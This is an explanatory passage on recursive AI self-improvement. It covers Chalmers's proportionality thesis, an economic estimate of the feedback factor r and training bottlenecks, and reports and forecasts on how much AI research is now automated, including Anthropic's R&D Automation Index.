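The amplification premise depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so *r* does not fall below 1. He supports it by comparing Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who invents nothing comparable. This is thin evidence, because Turing built on the work of many other people. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

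Economists have started to estimate the strength of the loop. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model it as a product of three quantities:

*r* = (efficiency gained per unit of research) × (research gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

Each is a ratio of proportional changes. They set the first to 1, because algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly triples. The third is about 6.5 if capability is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. For *r* to pass 1, one extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which gives

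*r* = 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

So the loop adds to progress but does not sustain it. They also think the 9 percent figure has been rising and do not rule out that *r* will soon pass 1.

The estimate is very rough, as they acknowledge. They cite another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent and mean that *r* is already above 1. If research effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 22 percent. Nobody outside the companies has the data to choose between these numbers, and the speed of progress alone doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, notes that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

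A loop that starts above 1 can also drop below it. Suppose that training a model takes two steps of 50 hours each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times faster. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and speeding up the fast step further would save almost nothing. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system made one calculation used in training the company's models 23 percent faster, which cut the training time by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the part AI can't improve holds it back.

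Research may also get harder. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at the same rate now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that training more people takes years, whereas a company could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours or weeks. That works only if the artificial researchers are good enough and do not have to wait for computers to run their experiments.

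### How much AI research machines do

AI companies report that the loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is already running in part. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on a benchmark for reproducing the results of published papers from their code and data, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top fifteen months later.

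Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, from September 2026, is the most direct measure so far. It estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude under human supervision rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so the exact share is doubtful, but rating errors could explain the whole rise only if they had changed a great deal in those six months. A larger share does not necessarily mean faster progress. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, like the slow step in the training example.

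Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Automating AI Research* that there is at least a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He describes this as a reluctant view. A September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers, reported in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes some tentative extrapolations in which AI automates research projects of several months by mid-2028. These forecasts are compatible with an *r* below 1, because a machine could design its successor without help even if each step were harder than the last.
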